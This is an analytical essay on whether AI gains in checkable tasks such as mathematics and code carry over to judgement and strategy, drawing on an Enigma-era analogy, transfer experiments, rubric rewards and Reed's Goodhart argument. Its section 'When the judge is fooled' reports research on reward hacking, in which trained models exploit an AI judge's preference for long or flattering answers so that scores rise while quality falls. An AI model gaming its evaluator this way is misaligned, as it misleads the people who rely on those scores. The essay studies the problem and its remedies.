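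AI forecasters already relieve some of this pressure. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A forecaster who has worked with Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that working out how to use forecasts in decisions may be the harder problem.

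### What Britain did with Enigma

Britain's lead in codebreaking during the Second World War shows how judgement, secrecy and numbers can each limit a technical advantage. In spring 1941, British codebreakers reading German air force messages encrypted with the Enigma machine learned of a planned airborne invasion of Crete. General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the Allied troops there, received the details a week in advance. He had more soldiers than the attackers, though many of his were poorly armed.

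The invasion began on 20 May. Freyberg kept strong forces near the coast in case of a sea landing, and by the end of the second day the Germans held the airfield at Maleme and were flying in reinforcements. They controlled the island by 1 June. The historian Antony Beevor argues that Freyberg misread a decoded message and expected a much larger sea landing than the Germans had planned. Freyberg's son claimed instead that his father had understood the danger but was forbidden to move troops on the basis of Enigma alone, in case the Germans guessed that their cipher was broken. Depending on which account is right, Britain's lead in codebreaking failed at Crete because Freyberg misjudged the intelligence or because the need for secrecy kept him from acting on it.

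A few months later, in October 1941, Alan Turing and three other codebreakers wrote to Winston Churchill that they were finding the keys to German naval messages at least twelve hours late every day because one section needed about twenty more clerks. Churchill ordered that they immediately get what they wanted. By 1945 about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the codebreakers' headquarters, and many of them translated messages, compared them with earlier ones and decided which commanders needed to know.

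That organisation made the same kind of lead far more useful, for example in routing convoys away from German submarines. Germany never discovered the secret, but the Soviet Union did, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, was passing it decoded messages.

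## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest

Bletchley Park needed thousands of people because its machines could do only part of the work. An actor with a superhuman AI programmer would need fewer such people if the AI's skill carried over to judgement and strategy, which means that training on some tasks also improved performance on others. There are three ways a lead in checkable tasks could spread:

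- Training on mathematics and code may directly make a model better at other things.
- Developers may make uncheckable tasks roughly checkable, using lists of criteria, AI judges or simulators.
- An AI that is superhuman at AI research may invent better ways to learn everything else.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues ran an early controlled test. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model, only on mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer, and another learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on three groups of four tests each.

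| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores in all three groups of tests, while imitation sharply lowered them in the last group. But about two-thirds of the gain in the second group came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The initial score is so low that the model may often have failed to answer in the required form. Scores on the other three tests in that group rose by an average of 9.5 points.

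Later work found that skill carried over less consistently. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics data. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved the Qwen model's programming but did not help it in every other area.

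In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the choice of problems or of reward matters more. They trained the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time. In some runs a verifier checked the final answer, and in others a reward model, an AI trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the whole reply. The conversation column below shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's reply to one from an early version of GPT-4.

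| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 65.9 |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved performance in programming and conversation. But training on open-ended requests, which have no answer key, improved performance in mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did. This suggests that much of the gain comes from abilities the model already had, which several kinds of training can bring out.

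A model of the same size trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored 65.0 on conversation, about the same as the models trained on 5,000. An actor with a lot of computing power might therefore get little more carry-over than one with much less. A second AI judge gave lower scores but still ranked the model trained on open-ended requests first.

Other studies found surprisingly wide or surprisingly narrow carry-over. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on logic puzzles, with no mathematics problems at this stage. The share of hard olympiad problems within its reach rose from 16% to 36%. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the gains from a standard training method on one set of programming problems didn't carry over to other sets. Methods that concentrated on rejected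 programs did better, perhaps because tests let some wrong programs pass.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines models that were each trained in one of four fields, namely mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning. It calculates a minimum accuracy that each model can be expected to reach in the other three fields. Nine of the twelve pairings of training field and test field improved on the untrained model. Training on mathematics helped other fields the most, while training on database queries lowered the mathematics score by about 4 points.

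All these models are small by 2026 standards, and they trained for hours or days. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also points out that most open research trains models in one field and reports gains only there. The large laboratories could run much better tests, but they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

### Why training helps some tasks and harms others

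Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a model in which an AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours strategies that earned rewards and suppresses the rest. On a new task similar to the training problems, the chance of picking a strategy that works becomes

P(favoured and works) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities describe the AI before training. Suppose it would have used strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training favours A and B. If the new task needs B, the chance of picking it rises from 30% to 37.5%. If the task needs C, the chance falls from 20% to zero. Real training stops before this extreme, but the example shows how the same training can help with one task and harm another. Looking for a single decisive calculation, for instance, often works in mathematics and seldom settles a negotiation.

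The researchers found some evidence of this narrowing. In 16 attempts at a question, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies before training and 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the 16 earlier attempts at the same question.

Narrowing also matters for search. Training usually raised the share of problems the model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. An actor planning a very large search might therefore do better with a less heavily trained model. But on BoxNet, a task the model had rarely solved before training, both success rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts.

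*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) makes a related distinction between choosing an approach and executing it. Training models on artificial reasoning tasks improved their general approach to real mathematics problems, but they still needed practice in mathematics to do long mechanical work, such as dividing polynomials. If judgement works the same way, a superhuman mathematician might approach a business problem sensibly and still get the details wrong.

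These experiments also involve mathematics far below the superhuman level. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton expects progress at that level to depend increasingly on intuitions specific to each area of mathematics, so he doubts that carry-over will be a dominant effect. Specialised mathematical skill seems to carry over little in people, and he thinks AI usually transfers skills less well than people do.

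### How a rubric turns judgement into a score

If skill doesn't spread by itself, developers can try to score the other tasks directly. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions:

1. A strong AI reads a question and a good reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria.
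2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The model in training writes 16 replies to the question.
4. An AI judge decides which criteria each reply meets.
5. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all of them.
6. Training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely.

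Suppose someone asks about chest pain, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind: tell the person to call an ambulance (weight 1.0), ask about other symptoms (0.7), use plain language (0.3), and avoid suggesting that they wait and see (0.9). A reply that does everything except ask about other symptoms scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. A mathematics problem with a known answer is the simplest case, because its rubric has only one criterion.

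The best version, in which the judge saw the criteria but gave one overall mark, scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on a medical benchmark than training on a judge's plain mark from 1 to 10. In another comparison, a model trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9%, and one trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. When the AI wrote the rubrics without seeing reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. So the method depends partly on somebody already knowing a good answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants better judgement than any human has.

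Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, applied rubrics to research planning, which is close to what researchers call taste. They had an AI extract research goals and grading criteria from thousands of published papers. They then trained a model to write plans for those goals, using a frozen copy of the same model to grade them. The copy could grade the plans because it was given the criteria, which the model writing them didn't have. Human experts in machine learning spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's to the original model's for 70% of the goals.

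This is one of the better results suggesting that skill carries over to uncheckable work, since human experts confirmed the improvement. But they judged only the written plans, and an appealing plan can still lead to a failed experiment. The researchers also had to limit the plans' length, because longer plans met more criteria and AI judges tend to prefer them.

### When the judge is fooled

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as

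score = true quality + bias + random error

The judge's bias might be a preference for long or flattering answers. An actor with enough computing power can average out the judge's random error by asking it many times, but the bias remains. Training rewards anything that raises the score, so it can make answers longer or more flattering whether or not they also get better.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions using scores from a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, they also had the model graded by a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. Both scores rose until about step 240. The cheap judge's score then kept rising, to 72%, while the stronger judge's score fell from its peak of 31.2%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points.

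One remedy is to leave out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raises the score. With about half the criteria left out, the average score from the stronger judge late in the science training was 57.4, compared with 50.4 without this change, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts, and the two methods could be combined.

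*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's apparent gains in medical training were more reliable when a stronger AI judge graded its answers. The paper examined criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy according to its training judge. With a weak training judge, the share of these that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Often the training judge had accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

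Better judges take more computing power to run, so having more of it can bring some progress even on tasks without an automatic check. But a good judge can't correct a bad rubric. After medical training with the stronger judge, AI judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead someone, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something.

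When a task has a measurable result, such as the price in a negotiation, a simulator can score it without a rubric. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training a small model to haggle in one simulated market raised its score in a similar one from 0.174 to 0.491. Training it on a calendar task made it worse on average at the other five kinds of negotiation. *MARO* (2026) reports that training in simulated social games improved scores in mathematics, which is checkable, and that complex games helped more than simple ones. Neither paper shows how the models would do against real people with something at stake.

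### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

Tom Reed thinks such substitutes will fail for most of the abilities that matter. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would get better at tests and only appear to approach general superintelligence. His argument has five steps:

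1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies don't have the data that their models would need for this practice, and for most tasks the data don't exist.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't supply the data, partly because they would have to include the preferences of real people, which nobody knows until those people act.
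5. Superhuman ability at most tasks therefore has to wait until people use AI for those tasks throughout the economy.

Reed's main evidence that skill needs practice is how AI companies spend their money. They buy training environments from firms such as Mechanize, which says one of its engineers spends a week on an environment that fixes a single observed failure. If skills spread easily, companies would have little need to buy these environments. But the experiments with puzzles and mathematics show that practice at one task can help with another, so Reed's claim is too strong. A weaker version, that a model needs practice at something similar, fits most of the evidence.

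One reader objects that neural networks sometimes "grok" a subject, meaning they suddenly learn the general rule after a long period of apparent memorising. Skill at checkable tasks could therefore start to carry over broadly without much warning. This is possible but hard to test, because, as the reader admits, nobody knows how much training it would take.

Reed's point about missing data is more convincing. The internet contains a huge amount of code, which is the work itself, but for most other jobs it contains descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. He writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a stage of start-up funding).

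But the leading laboratories have millions of customers, and they use their own models for programming and, to some extent, for legal work and marketing. The reader also suggests that companies could start with industries where it is easy to introduce AI and collect feedback, perhaps business software. Even if Reed is right, a lead could then still spread, but less quickly and less secretly. A secret government project would have the most difficulty, because it would have few users to learn from.

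### Learning from fewer examples

Those who disagree with Reed mainly hope that superhuman AI researchers will invent methods that need far less practice. Suppose a skill now takes a million examples to learn, and a new method reduces this to 1,000. A company that makes 2,000 large sales a year could collect enough examples in six months, but a foreign ministry that makes ten major decisions a year would still need a century. Faster learning would therefore make many commercial tasks learnable long before it helped much with rare strategic ones, unless training on other subjects could make up for the missing examples.

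Reed doubts that such methods are close. He cites arguments that most gains in efficiency so far have come from better data rather than better algorithms. He also thinks researchers can't choose between two learning methods without a varied set of real problems to test them on. This seems only partly right, because researchers could hold back some of the problems they already have and measure how quickly each method learns them. Such a test would be informative about new games or new branches of science, but less so about winning an election.

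Ryan Greenblatt is more optimistic in the discussion of Hilton's forecast. He expects that fully automating research engineering would make AI progress perhaps three times as fast, though that automation would require some skill at tasks without a formal check. He also sees a decent chance that skill at tasks that are easy to check carries over well beyond them. This is an informed guess, for which he cites no experiments. Cunningham and colleagues leave the question open, since their economic model treats narrow and broad capability separately.

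### Can a computer stand in for real people?

Reed bases his claim about preferences on the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. A company learns what people want by seeing what they buy, and this information doesn't exist anywhere before a new product goes on sale. An AI couldn't work it out by thinking harder, however intelligent it was.

The reward model that Yin and colleagues used is a partial counterexample, because it learned from past human choices and then scored thousands of new replies without further human input. AI has also beaten champion debaters in argument, where success depends entirely on other people's reactions. So preferences about conversation seem stable enough for a model to learn them once and reuse them.

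Yet people had to make those choices first, and the experiments with rubrics show how a model can learn in training to exploit a fixed substitute for human judgement. New products and wars are harder to predict than conversations, because customers and enemies respond to what the AI does. Reed thinks, for example, that AI could speed up the design work involved in choosing the drone that would help Ukraine most, but would still need advice from soldiers and the results of failed prototypes.

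### Fourteen requirements instead of one

People may also underestimate progress on hard tasks because they score each task only as passed or failed. One researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two AI debaters take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, and one of them argues for the wrong digit. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and gave each model three attempts.

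Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, after which most succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the game correctly. o1 was the first to build a genuine version of the debate, and o3 made only small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent.

The final success can look sudden because the chances of meeting each requirement multiply, as do the chances of getting each step of a proof right. The table assumes that the 14 chances are equal and independent.

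| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

The example also shows that a task can look uncheckable because the attempts are so bad. In 2023 a verifier would have had almost nothing to grade, but it could have used the same 14 requirements to reward partly correct programs. AI's failures at open-ended research may hide similar progress.

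However, this is only one task, and it is mostly programming. The researcher could write the list because the experiment had already succeeded. Nobody could write an equally reliable list for ending a war, and a model might meet most of the items on a less reliable list without bringing peace any closer.

### Results that would favour each side

A laboratory could test direct carry-over by training one copy of a leading model for several more months on checkable tasks only, then comparing how well it and the original choose research projects or run real shops. If the extra training helped with this work about as much as it helped with programming, a lead in checkable tasks would be very hard to confine to those tasks. If the programming scores rose but the shops did no better, Reed's side would have the stronger case.

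The evidence on rubric training doesn't yet show whether the resulting research plans work when someone carries them out. Researchers could test this by carrying out a random sample of plans from Goel's trained and original models, without knowing which model wrote which. If the trained model's plans led to better experiments, rubric training would have improved something close to research taste. If experts preferred its plans but the experiments turned out no better, the training would mainly have taught it to write plans that appeal to experts.

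Reed's claim about deployment needs to be tested on a job that is new to the model. Developers would improve the model for a year without data from that job, then count how many real cases it needed to match an experienced professional. A few dozen would suggest that better learning methods can replace most of the practice Reed considers necessary. If the model needed tens of thousands, and a model from a year earlier had needed about as many, a lead in AI research would extend to such jobs only as fast as its owner could find customers.
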